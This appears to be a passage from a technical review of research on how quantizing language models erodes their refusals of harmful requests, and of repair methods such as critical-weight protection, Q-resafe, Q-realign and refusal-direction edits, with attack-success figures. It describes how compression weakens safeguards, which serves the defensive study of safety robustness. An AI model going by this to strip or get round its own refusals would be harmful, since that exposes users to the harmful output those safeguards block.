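Calibrating on the right text tripled the math score at 3 bits but added only 2.4 points at 4 bits. If refusal behaves like these skills, calibrating on safety text would help a great deal at 3 bits and only slightly at 4. Yang and colleagues saw a larger effect at 4 bits when they measured whether GPTQ models still made the same decisions about unanswerable questions. Refusal might be closer to that case, because it also involves a decision that ordinary text rarely calls for.

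A quantizer could still overfit to the chosen examples. Xiao and colleagues checked this with their own method, which also keeps a few important weights at 16 bits. They calibrated the model on humanities questions, science questions or Wikipedia, then tested it on humanities questions. At 3 bits the scores were 60.2, 59.9 and 56.5 percent, so science questions gave about 90 percent of the improvement over Wikipedia that humanities questions gave. At 2 bits the scores were 48.0, 37.6 and 31.2 percent, and that share fell to less than 40 percent. By analogy, calibrating on refusals about weapons might also protect refusals about fraud at moderate compression, but less reliably at extreme compression.

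Another way to avoid overfitting to calibration text is to use none. *AlphaQ* (2026) chooses bit-widths for mixture-of-experts models without calibration data, and reports better general results than a method that uses it. A lack of refusal examples in the calibration text can't cause such a method to neglect refusal, but the method can't give refusal extra protection either.

### Critical weight protection

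Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, score every weight and keep the highest-scoring ones at 16 bits. For a weight θ, the score combines squared gradients, the usual estimate of Fisher information, from four kinds of text:

$$S(\theta)=I_{\text{safe}}+I_{\text{fair}}-\beta\,(I_{\text{instructions}}+I_{\text{Wikipedia}})$$

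Each I is the average squared gradient over 128 examples. I_safe comes from harmful requests in AdvBench. I_fair comes from pairs of sentences, one stereotyped and one not, with a loss that increases with the model's preference for either one. The subtracted terms come from ordinary instructions and Wikipedia text and are weighted by β, which is usually 1.

AdvBench pairs each harmful request with the opening of a compliant answer, and the paper doesn't specify whether I_safe used those openings or refusals.

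Because of the subtraction, a weight that matters mostly for general ability scores below zero, which is lower than the zero given to a weight that affects nothing. The method can therefore keep useless weights at 16 bits while rounding some of the weights that matter most for ordinary tasks.

In the main tests, Al Hakim and colleagues kept 60 percent of the weights at 16 bits and used AWQ to round the rest to 4. That averages 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight, almost three times the size of a 4-bit model. The file would also have to record which weights stayed at 16 bits. They report no memory or speed measurements. Finding the critical weights doesn't require retraining, but it does require computing gradients, which takes more memory than the forward passes AWQ needs.

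### Results in English, Korean and Arabic

The main safety test was MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests in each language. Each model answered every request three times, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite labeled the answers safe, unsafe or invalid. The table gives the percentage labeled safe.

| Model and language | 16 bits | GPTQ, 4 bits | AWQ, 4 bits | AWQ with protection, 11.2 bits | LLM.int8(), 8 bits |
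|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, English | 92.9 | 93.4 | 93.7 | 92.5 | 93.1 |
| Gemma 7B, Korean | 50.9 | 43.9 | 45.3 | 54.5 | 49.8 |
| Gemma 7B, Arabic | 57.1 | 55.8 | 56.0 | 62.4 | 58.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, English | 83.3 | 78.7 | 80.6 | 90.3 | 83.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Korean | 15.2 | 6.9 | 9.6 | 66.1 | 13.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Arabic | 31.9 | 15.3 | 24.7 | 89.1 | 28.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, English | 87.1 | 87.0 | 87.7 | 88.6 | 88.1 |
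| Qwen2.5 7B, Korean | 81.3 | 74.5 | 80.2 | 90.1 | 81.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Arabic | 81.4 | 72.3 | 77.6 | 89.1 | 81.8 |

AWQ and GPTQ left the English safety scores of Gemma and Qwen essentially unchanged, so there was no loss for protection to repair in those models. Only Llama's English safety score fell, by 2.6 points with AWQ and 4.6 with GPTQ.

GPTQ reduced the percentage of safe answers more than AWQ did in all six Korean and Arabic comparisons. This fits the expectation that GPTQ does more harm to whatever its calibration text lacks, since that text is mostly English. But a lower safe percentage doesn't always mean more unsafe answers, because some answers were invalid, meaning irrelevant or unintelligible. In Korean, GPTQ raised Llama's invalid answers from 58.1 to 72.2 percent, while its unsafe answers fell from 26.3 to 20.5 percent. Llama mainly got worse at Korean, not more willing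 to help with harmful requests. Gemma's decline in Korean is better evidence of a safety loss, since its unsafe answers rose by 4 percentage points with AWQ and 6 with GPTQ.

The protected version of Llama gave safe answers to 66.1 percent of the Korean requests, more than four times the original's 15.2 percent. This is hard to explain, because keeping some weights at their original values should bring a quantized model back toward the original, not far beyond it. The paper doesn't report how many of the protected model's answers were invalid, but it can't be more than 33.9 percent, so the model must also have answered intelligibly much more often than the original did. A difference in prompt format or software could explain such a jump, as could a general shift toward refusing.

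Al Hakim and colleagues didn't test for over-refusal, but they did compare the models' answers to ordinary instructions with those of an older model. The protected Llama won 74.4 percent of the comparisons and the original won 66.8 percent, so the protected model wasn't refusing everything. But plain AWQ also raised Llama's win rate, to 72.0 percent, and Qwen's by 5.8 points, which suggests that this test doesn't precisely measure how rounding affects a model.

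Two more English tests showed smaller effects. On Do-Not-Answer, a set of 939 requests that models should decline, AWQ raised Gemma's harmful answers from 5.4 to 8.0 percent, and protection lowered them to 6.6 percent. For HEx-PHI, a set of 300 requests, the researchers sampled answers under 49 settings and kept the one that looked most harmful. Qwen's attack success rate rose from 12.7 to 14.0 percent with AWQ and fell to 10.0 percent with protection. AdvBench supplied the requests for scoring, so the gains on other test sets suggest that the method didn't simply overfit to those prompts.

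The effects on bias were small. AWQ lowered Gemma's score on a combined test of stereotyping and language ability from 66.8 to 66.0, and protection brought it back to 66.5. On multiple-choice questions in English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish, both versions of all three models stayed within about 0.01 of the original on a scale from −1 to 1, so there was little change to repair.

Protecting fewer weights worked about as well in the tests that Al Hakim and colleagues ran on Llama.

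| Weights kept at 16 bits | Average bits | HEx-PHI attack success | Do-Not-Answer harmful answers | SafetyBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 11.2 | 7.3% | 4.3% | 75.7% |
| 40% | 8.8 | 7.0% | 5.1% | 76.1% |
| 20% | 6.4 | 6.7% | 4.8% | 73.8% |
| None (AWQ) | 4 | 9.0% | 6.0% | 75.9% |

They also tried the scoring rule from Q-resafe, Chen and colleagues' method for repairing quantized models, which multiplies each weight by its gradient. It did better on Do-Not-Answer at every share but worse on HEx-PHI, so neither score is clearly a better guide to safety. When they applied their own method to a GPTQ version of Qwen, attack success on HEx-PHI fell from 15.0 to 13.7 percent, a difference of four requests.

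### Spending the same bits evenly

The 8-bit results from the same study are the best available test of whether targeting is necessary. In all nine rows of the MultiJail table, LLM.int8() came closer to the original model than the protected version did, and it used fewer bits. Using 8 bits throughout therefore looks like the better choice for preserving the original model's behavior. Protection produced higher safety scores, but without an over-refusal test it isn't clear that they are an improvement.

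When Al Hakim and colleagues reversed the fairness score to protect the weights most important for general ability, Gemma's combined stereotyping score fell to 64.9, below plain AWQ. So the choice of weights can matter at the same size, but they tested this only for bias and didn't compare their chosen weights with a random 60 percent.

Keeping a fraction k of the weights at 16 bits instead of 4 adds 12k bits per weight on average. If each extra bit divides the squared error by 4, spreading those bits evenly across all the weights would remove a fraction 1 − 4^(−12k) of the damage to safety. Protecting selected weights works better than this only if they account for more than that fraction of the damage.

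| Weights kept at 16 bits | Average bits | Share of the damage they must account for |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.12 | 15% |
| 3% | 4.36 | 39% |
| 20% | 6.4 | 96% |
| 60% | 11.2 | Over 99.9% |

Targeting therefore makes most sense for a very small set of weights, and Qi and colleagues' noise test suggests that such a set may exist. Xiao and colleagues show that the approach can work for ordinary skills, though they didn't test safety. Their method rates each weight by the product of its size, its gradient and its expected rounding error. At an average of 3.12 bits, it scored 63.3 percent on the broad exam, compared with 58.7 to 62.0 percent for three other methods at slightly more bits.

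Chen and colleagues tested a training-free variant of Q-resafe that keeps the weights most important for safety at 16 bits and rounds the rest to 4. Across six sampling settings, attack success for Llama 2 7B rose by at most 1.3 points over the original model, compared with 4.5 to 17.3 points for plain AWQ. The paper's text gives AWQ's attack success at a temperature of 0.95 as 42.4 percent, but that figure belongs to another setting. The paper's table shows a rise from 29.8 to 37.1 percent at that temperature. Q-resafe selects 60 percent of weights by default. If this variant did too, the model labeled "4-bit" averaged 11.2 bits per weight.

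### Finding where safety needs the bits

Xu and colleagues directly compared two ways to allocate the same number of bits, though in the key-value cache instead of the weights. To find the layers that matter most for refusal, they quantized the cache of one layer at a time and counted the refusals lost across a set of at least 50 harmful prompts. In Qwen2.5 7B, quantizing only the first layer's cache to 3 bits removed 68.8 percent of refusals.

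They then quantized all but two layers of the cache to 4 bits. Qwen lost 1.9 percent of its refusals when the first two layers stayed at 16 bits, but 88.9 percent, almost as many as with no protection, when the two layers were chosen by a measure of attention. The paper lists the extra memory as 7 percent, but that is the share of layers protected. Two layers at 16 bits and 26 at 4 average 4.86 bits, which takes 21 percent more memory than 4 bits throughout. Even so, protecting the first two layers clearly worked better here than giving every layer the same number of bits, because Qwen broke down in general even with 6 bits in every layer. The first two layers are therefore probably important for everything the model does.

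In other models the choice of layers mattered much less. Mistral 7B lost 10.4 percent of its refusals with the first two layers protected and 9.8 percent with the attention-based choice. Protecting the three layers that looked most important for refusal was worse than either, with a loss of 13.7 percent. *OneComp* (2026) found that the general benefits of mixed precision for weights also varied by model. Mixed precision restored the performance Llama 3 8B had lost in a fragile 4-bit format but helped Qwen3 8B little.

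Searching for safety neurons can point to different layers from the two that Xu and colleagues needed to protect. *Tripwire* (2026) selected 2,500 neurons associated with safety in each of three models and found almost none in the early layers. In Qwen2.5 7B, most were in layers 15 to 21, far from those two layers. Both studies can be right because they concern different parts of the model. Errors in an early layer could corrupt the information that later safety neurons depend on, no matter how precisely those neurons are stored.

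A neuron linked to refusal may control only how the refusal is worded. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) identified 50 such neurons in Qwen3 4B, out of about 350,000. Disabling them changed the form of the response on 80 percent of 520 harmful requests, but the model almost never complied. Giving those neurons extra bits would preserve the usual refusal phrases, so the model would pass a test that counts those phrases whether or not it still refused. Le (2026), in *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model*, proposes mixed-precision designs that preserve safety neurons. Such a design would work only if the selected neurons affect whether the model refuses as well as how it words the refusal.

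## Quantization losses and repairs that target alignment

Developers can try to protect safety behavior during quantization by minimizing a different kind of error, even on ordinary calibration text. They can also repair the model afterward, or train it beforehand to tolerate rounding. Methods of all three kinds have improved safety scores. But some involve further safety training, which would help even without quantization, and the studies didn't test whether the improved models refuse more harmless requests.

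### Contrastive Alignment Quantization

Wee and colleagues first posted Contrastive Alignment Quantization in November 2025. It compares the quantized model with the original chat model and with the base model from which the developer trained that chat model. The differences between the chat and base models reflect what later training added, including safety training. The method is designed to keep the quantized model close to the chat model and away from the base model.

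At each position in the calibration text, the program selects two sets of tokens. The top set T contains the k tokens that the chat model considers most probable. The difference set D contains the k tokens whose probabilities differ most between the chat and base models. Wee and colleagues use k = 500, out of a vocabulary of about 128,000 for Llama 3.1. The program rescales each model's probabilities to add up to 1 within each set, then computes

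$$L=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(C_T\parallel Q_T)-\alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(B_D\parallel Q_D)$$

where C, B and Q are the probabilities from the chat, base and quantized models, and α is 0.75. Lowering the first term pulls the quantized model toward the chat model. The second term has a minus sign, so raising it also lowers the loss, which pushes the quantized model away from the base model.

Suppose the vocabulary has five tokens, k is 2, and the next token is the first word of a reply to a harmful request.

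| First word | Base model | Chat model | Difference | Drifted copy | Overshooting copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 10% | 70% | 60 | 50% | 70% |
| Unfortunately | 10% | 15% | 5 | 15% | 15% |
| Sure | 50% | 8% | 42 | 25% | 1% |
| Here | 20% | 5% | 15 | 7% | 5% |
| The | 10% | 2% | 8 | 3% | 9% |

T consists of "Sorry" and "Unfortunately", and D consists of "Sorry" and "Sure". Within T, the chat model's probabilities become 82 and 18 percent and the drifted copy's become 77 and 23 percent, a divergence of 0.009. Within D, the base model's probabilities become 17 and 83 percent and the drifted copy's become 67 and 33 percent, a divergence of 0.533. The loss is 0.009 − 0.75 × 0.533 = −0.391.

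| Quantized copy | Pull term | Push term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drifted | 0.009 | 0.533 | −0.391 |
| Identical to the chat model | 0 | 1.465 | −1.099 |
| Overshooting | 0 | 3.104 | −2.328 |

The drift barely affects the pull term, because that term compares only two ways of starting a refusal. It clearly affects the push term, but the push term also gives the overshooting copy a better score than an exact copy of the chat model, because the loss keeps falling as the probability of "Sure" approaches zero. According to an appendix to the paper, the version of the loss with α = 1 and the whole vocabulary is lowest when the quantized model matches the chat model exactly, but the overshooting copy scores better than an exact match on that version too. This may help explain why perplexity rose to 69,031 when Wee and colleagues tried that version on Llama 3.1. With the two selected sets, perplexity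 stayed at 8.43.

The method can overshoot only so much because it doesn't retrain the weights. It builds on OSTQuant, which multiplies a layer's weights by a matrix and its activations by the inverse. The two changes cancel out before rounding, so adjusting the matrices changes only the rounding errors. The method adjusts the matrices to lower the loss, then rounds with GPTQ. For Llama 2 7B, this took 26 minutes on one A100 graphics card, compared with 22 for OSTQuant alone, and the finished model runs no slower.

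### Results with 4-bit weights and activations

OSTQuant was the strongest of the existing methods that Wee and colleagues tested. The table compares accuracy on SafetyBench with average accuracy on eleven general tasks.

| Model | SafetyBench: 16 bits | OSTQuant | Contrastive | General tasks: 16 bits | OSTQuant | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.6 | 57.5 | 60.1 | 68.0 | 65.3 | 65.5 |
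| Llama 2 7B | 50.0 | 48.9 | 49.7 | 62.3 | 60.2 | 59.1 |
| Qwen2 7B | 69.4 | 66.5 | 66.8 | 68.7 | 67.0 | 66.4 |

With OSTQuant, Llama 3.1 lost 5.1 points on SafetyBench and 2.7 on general tasks, while Llama 2 lost 1.1 and 2.2. The losses on the two tests aren't directly comparable, because random guessing gives a different score on each. A round-to-nearest copy of Qwen2 was so badly damaged that its scores, 36.5 percent on SafetyBench and 30.3 percent on general tasks, are rough estimates of the guessing scores. Llama 3.1 lost 20 percent of its accuracy above the guessing score on SafetyBench and 7 percent on general tasks. Qwen2 lost 9 and 4 percent, and Llama 2 lost 8 and 7 percent. The safety loss therefore looks disproportionate in Llama 3.1 and perhaps Qwen2, but not in Llama 2.

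The gap between safety and general-ability losses also depends on which general test is used. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Llama 3.1 fell by 5.5 points, slightly more than on SafetyBench. This drop was 13 percent of its accuracy above guessing, so the gap is smaller on this test.

The contrastive method recovered about half of Llama 3.1's SafetyBench loss and left MMLU unchanged. In the other two models, it gained 0.8 and 0.3 points on SafetyBench but lost 1.1 and 0.6 points on general tasks. Llama 2 13B, the largest model tested, averaged between 55 and 56 percent on SafetyBench in its original, OSTQuant and contrastive versions, so there was almost no loss to recover.

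The result for Llama 3.1 may also be somewhat inflated, because Wee and colleagues chose α and k by comparing SafetyBench scores on that model. As α rose from 0.1 to 1, the scores were 58.6, 58.7, 58.1, 60.1 and 59.0. The best setting may have scored highest partly by chance, and they report no repeated runs.

### Safety data and refusal tests

As Wee and colleagues state, the method needs no safety data; they calibrated on 128 samples of WikiText-2. But it does need the base model, which supplies information that ordinary calibration lacks and which not every developer releases. In a Wikipedia article, the tokens whose probabilities later training changed most are unlikely to be the first words of refusals. The changes more likely reflect differences in style, formatting or confidence. The method may therefore preserve the effects of later training in general, including its effects on safety.

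If the method did preserve refusals, that would be evidence against the simplest form of the calibration argument, because changing the distortion metric would be enough, even with the same Wikipedia text. A direct test would run the method twice, calibrating once on Wikipedia and once on harmful requests. Wee and colleagues leave the effect of calibration data to future work.

SafetyBench can't show whether refusals survived quantization, since the model Kharinaev and colleagues tested kept its score after its refusal direction was removed. The test also measures knowledge that didn't come from safety training. On questions about offensiveness, the base version of Llama 3.1 scored 69.4 percent and the chat version 56.8. The largest gain from the contrastive method was on privacy and property, where the score rose from 50.0 to 58.4 percent, slightly above the unquantized model's 57.8.

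Wee and colleagues measured attack success on AdvBench for Qwen2 7B and report that their method did best. But Qwen2 had the smallest SafetyBench gain, and they report no AdvBench test for Llama 3.1, which had the largest. The evidence therefore supports better safety knowledge in Llama 3.1 and some protection of refusal in Qwen2.

### Preference training after quantization

Q-resafe, from Chen and colleagues, repairs a model that someone has already quantized. For each prompt, the original model writes one answer and the quantized model writes another. The method labels the original's answer as preferred, so no person has to compare them. It then applies direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers:

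$$L=-\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{Q(y_o)}{Q_0(y_o)}-\beta\ln\frac{Q(y_q)}{Q_0(y_q)}\right)$$

Here y_o is the original model's answer and y_q is the quantized model's. Q₀ and Q are the probabilities of an answer before and during the repair. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the training reacts. The loss falls when the repair makes the original's answer more probable relative to the quantized model's. Even if both answers are good refusals in different words, the method teaches the model to prefer the original's wording.

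The program ranks the weights by the size of weight times gradient, updates the top 60 percent by default, and repeats the ranking every 1,000 steps. It rounds the update to the low-precision format, so the repaired 4-bit Llama 2 7B takes 3.5 GB, compared with 12.6 GB at 16 bits.

The table shows the effect of updating different shares of the weights in a 4-bit Llama 2 7B. The training prompts came from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations. The unquantized model answered 0.3 percent of the harmful test requests.

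| Weights updated | Harmful requests answered | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.6% | 2.1 |
| 80% | 1.6% | 1.8 |
| 60% | 1.8% | 1.2 |
| 40% | 5.5% | 0.8 |
| 20% | 13.9% | 0.5 |
| None | 42.2% | None |

Preference training repairs the safety loss, and selecting which weights to update makes the repair faster. In a separate comparison, ordinary preference training of a 4-bit model reduced attack success to 2.4 percent in 3.8 GPU-hours. Q-resafe, which updates only selected weights, reached the same rate in 1.2 GPU-hours.

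Training on ordinary conversations was enough to restore refusals. This is some evidence against the idea that the damage lay only in directions that harmful requests use, since training on harmless prompts should do little for such directions. However, the unrepaired rate of 42.2 percent is almost identical to the rate for QLoRA, which combines quantization with fine-tuning, so some of the damage may have come from fine-tuning. The repair also did more than restore the original model, since the repaired model scored 7.1 on MT-Bench, the graded conversation test, compared with 6.65 for the unquantized model.

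Q-resafe also reduced attack success in formats that use no calibration text, from 19.2 to 5.2 percent with LLM.int8() and from 23.9 to 5.5 percent with NF4. At 2 bits, the repaired model still answered 12.4 percent of harmful requests.

Chen and colleagues report even larger advantages for Q-resafe when the training set contains harmful examples. With ten such examples, Llama 2 answered 71 to 85 percent of harmful requests under three other 4-bit methods, compared with 13.5 percent under Q-resafe. But the other methods trained the model on the harmful answers in the examples, while Q-resafe's published procedure uses only the prompts and has the original model write the preferred answers. The gap therefore largely reflects the difference in training data.

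These tests show that preference training can restore refusals of blatantly harmful requests in two older models, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. Helpfulness dropped little on MT-Bench and a second test of ordinary instructions, but neither focuses on harmless requests that sound dangerous.

### Realignment during quantization

In *Q-realign*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) use quantization to repair damage from fine-tuning. They fine-tuned chat models on data that included harmful examples, which weakened refusal, and then tried to restore refusal while compressing the models to 8 bits.

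First, they train a simple classifier, called a probe, for each layer of the original chat model. It learns to separate activations on harmful requests from activations on harmless ones. During quantization of the fine-tuned model, the program adjusts two kinds of settings: how it scales each channel, and the limits beyond which it clips extreme weights. For harmless text, it minimizes the usual output error. For a harmful request, it minimizes

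$$\lambda\ln(1+e^{-s})$$

where s is the probe's score for the quantized activation and λ sets the weight of the safety goal. A higher score means the activation lies further on the harmful side. With λ = 1, the penalty is 3.05 at a score of −3, 0.69 at 0 and 0.05 at 3. The program therefore makes harmful requests easier to recognize but leaves activations on harmless text roughly where they were.

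The table shows results after fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, with 10 percent harmful examples mixed in.

| Model | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 44.2% | 8.7% | 48.3% | 47.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 67.1% | 4.0% | 68.8% | 66.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.4% | 5.8% | 74.3% | 72.8% |

Rounding to 8 bits normally changes a model very little, so the learned settings must account for most of this effect. Clipping in particular can change weights by much more than one rounding step. The procedure resembles a restricted form of retraining, and its success doesn't show that ordinary quantization would preserve refusal if the calibration text included harmful requests.

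The mix of calibration text affected the results of this procedure. Tan and colleagues used 150 harmful requests and 50 harmless examples. When they reduced the harmful share from 75 to 50 percent, Llama 2's rate of harmful answers rose from 8.7 to 15.8 percent. With only harmful requests, the model stopped producing coherent text, so its very low rate of harmful answers was not evidence of safety.

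The method works less well at the precision where quantization usually puts refusal at risk. With 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 13.6 percent of requests and scored 45.4 percent on MMLU. With weights and activations both at 4 bits, it gave harmful answers to only 2.9 percent, but its MMLU score dropped to 28.4 percent, close to what random guessing would get.

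The repair took only 1.4 GPU-hours and 7 GB of memory for a 7-billion-weight model on an A6000 graphics card, or about 40 minutes on a faster consumer card. The calibration and test requests came from different collections, so the probe didn't simply memorize the test. But Tan and colleagues measured safety only by harmful answers to AdvBench requests, so they didn't test disguised requests or other kinds of safety.

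### Strengthening the refusal direction

Chhabra and Khalili propose a correction that needs no training. It takes the original model's refusal direction r and edits two weight matrices in one layer of the compressed model:

$$W_{\text{new}}=W+\alpha\,r\,r^{\top}W$$

This amplifies whatever the layer adds along the refusal direction. If r has length 1 and α is 0.01, a contribution of 5 becomes 5.05. But r is the raw difference between average activations, so it can be much longer. If its length is 10, the same contribution doubles to 10. The paper sets α to 0.01 for one matrix and 0.02 for the other.

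The correction was tested only on pruned models. In Llama 2 7B pruned with ordinary instructions, the success rate of attacks with adversarial suffixes fell from 24 percent to about 14, a relative reduction of 41 percent. Some of the other reductions are tiny in absolute terms. For plain requests to one pruned Llama 3 8B, the reported relative reduction is 18.4 percent, but that model had answered only 1 of 100 requests before the correction. In one of the 20 comparisons, attack success rose slightly. Accuracy on five general tests changed by at most 2 points.

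The correction is less obviously useful for quantized models, because their refusal directions were already almost identical to the originals. Amplification might still help a model that only narrowly refuses harmful requests, but nobody seems to have tried it. The edited weights would generally no longer fit the allowed 4-bit values, so the developer would have to round them again or store that layer at higher precision. Amplification could also increase refusals of borderline harmless requests, an effect the study didn't measure. The study measured safety by checking for stock refusal phrases, which is a weak test of a method that makes those phrases more likely.

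### Training for rounding in advance

The remaining approach is to make refusal more robust before anyone quantizes the model. This would suit open-weight models, because developers can't control how other people compress them.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, measure sturdiness as the average rise in the safety-training loss f when random noise disturbs the weights θ:

$$\text{gap}=\mathbb{E}_v\,[f(\theta+\rho v)]-f(\theta)$$

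Here v is random noise and ρ is its size. For small noise, the gap is about ½ρ² times the sum of the loss's curvatures in every direction. Noise therefore does little damage if the loss is flat around the trained weights, but if the loss curves upward steeply, even small rounding errors could undo the training.

Their remedy is zeroth-order optimization, which estimates how to change the weights without computing gradients. It measures the loss after adding a random disturbance and again after subtracting it:

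$$g=\frac{f(\theta+\beta v)-f(\theta-\beta v)}{2\beta}\,v$$

Here β is the size of the disturbance. If adding the disturbance gives the higher loss, the program moves the weights the other way. Because the program measures the loss only at disturbed weights, it tends to move toward flatter regions. The method is slow, so Liu and colleagues first run 100 steps of ordinary safety training and use zeroth-order steps only to refine the result. They apply the zeroth-order steps to the layers where noise and quantization raise the safety loss most.

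The table shows the share of HarmBench requests that Llama 3 8B answered harmfully.

| Stage | 16 bits | 4-bit weights | 4-bit weights and activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 10.7% | 21.0% | 25.7% |
| After more safety training | 6.7% | 9.0% | 14.7% |
| After zeroth-order refinement | 7.0% | 9.0% | 12.3% |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary safety training. With 4-bit weights, it accounted for the entire drop from 21.0 to 9.0 percent. It also reduced the damage from quantization, from a 10.3-point rise to a 2.3-point rise. The refinement helped mainly when activations were also at 4 bits, though by two other scoring methods it helped modestly with 4-bit weights alone.

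Selecting which layers to refine didn't always help either. When Liu and colleagues refined the model without selecting layers, the version with 4-bit weights answered 6.7 percent of requests harmfully, a lower rate than with selection. When activations were also at 4 bits, the rate was lower with selection, at 12.3 percent compared with 14.0 percent without it.

The refinement took 152 seconds, compared with 1,147 for the safety training, and needed about a third of the memory. The safety training also reduced general ability more than the refinement did. At 4-bit weights, average accuracy on eleven general tasks was 65.3 percent for the original model, 62.7 after safety training and 62.2 after refinement.

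In the study's noise tests, the mildest random noise in the weights raised perplexity from 8.3 to 10.4 and attack success from 10.7 to 14.7 percent. Quantizing the weights to 4 bits raised perplexity only to 9.0 but attack success to 21.0 percent. Quantization therefore damaged refusal more and ordinary prediction less than the noise did, which is what the calibration argument implies for a calibrated quantizer. But random noise and rounding also distribute error differently among large and small weights, so a round-to-nearest copy would be a better comparison.

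An earlier defense, in *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities Even in Aligned LLMs* (2025), adds noise to activations during safety training. Adding noise to insensitive layers barely improved resistance, and adding it to every layer raised perplexity without making the model any safer than adding it to the sensitive layers alone. Noise 10 percent larger than the chosen level cut attack success by only about half, much less than the chosen level did. A developer who doesn't know how others will compress a model may struggle to pick the right amount of noise.

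### Scale, reproduction and hidden losses

No independent group appears to have published a reproduction of any of these methods. The Q-resafe, activation-noise defense and zeroth-order papers also share an author, so their results are not fully independent of one another.

| Method | Damage it was tested on | Main safety measure | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive Alignment Quantization | Quantization | Multiple-choice safety questions | Llama 2 13B |
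| Q-resafe | Quantization and fine-tuning | Answers to harmful requests | Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B |
| Q-realign | Fine-tuning | Answers to harmful requests | Gemma 2 9B |
| Refusal-direction correction | Pruning | Missing refusal phrases | Llama 3 8B |
| Zeroth-order refinement | Quantization and noise | Answers to harmful requests | Llama 3 8B |

None of these is a large current model, and none is a mixture-of-experts model. Tan and colleagues estimate that one consumer graphics card has enough memory for Q-realign to handle 30 billion weights, but they didn't test Q-realign's effect on safety at that size.

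A better overall score after a repair could also hide lost refusals. Xu and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 65.3 percent of HarmBench requests with a 16-bit key-value cache and 76.6 percent with a 3-bit cache, but with the 3-bit cache it answered 12.0 percent of the requests it had originally refused. The repair studies mostly report only overall rates, so they can't show whether a repaired model recovered the refusals it had lost or gained different ones.
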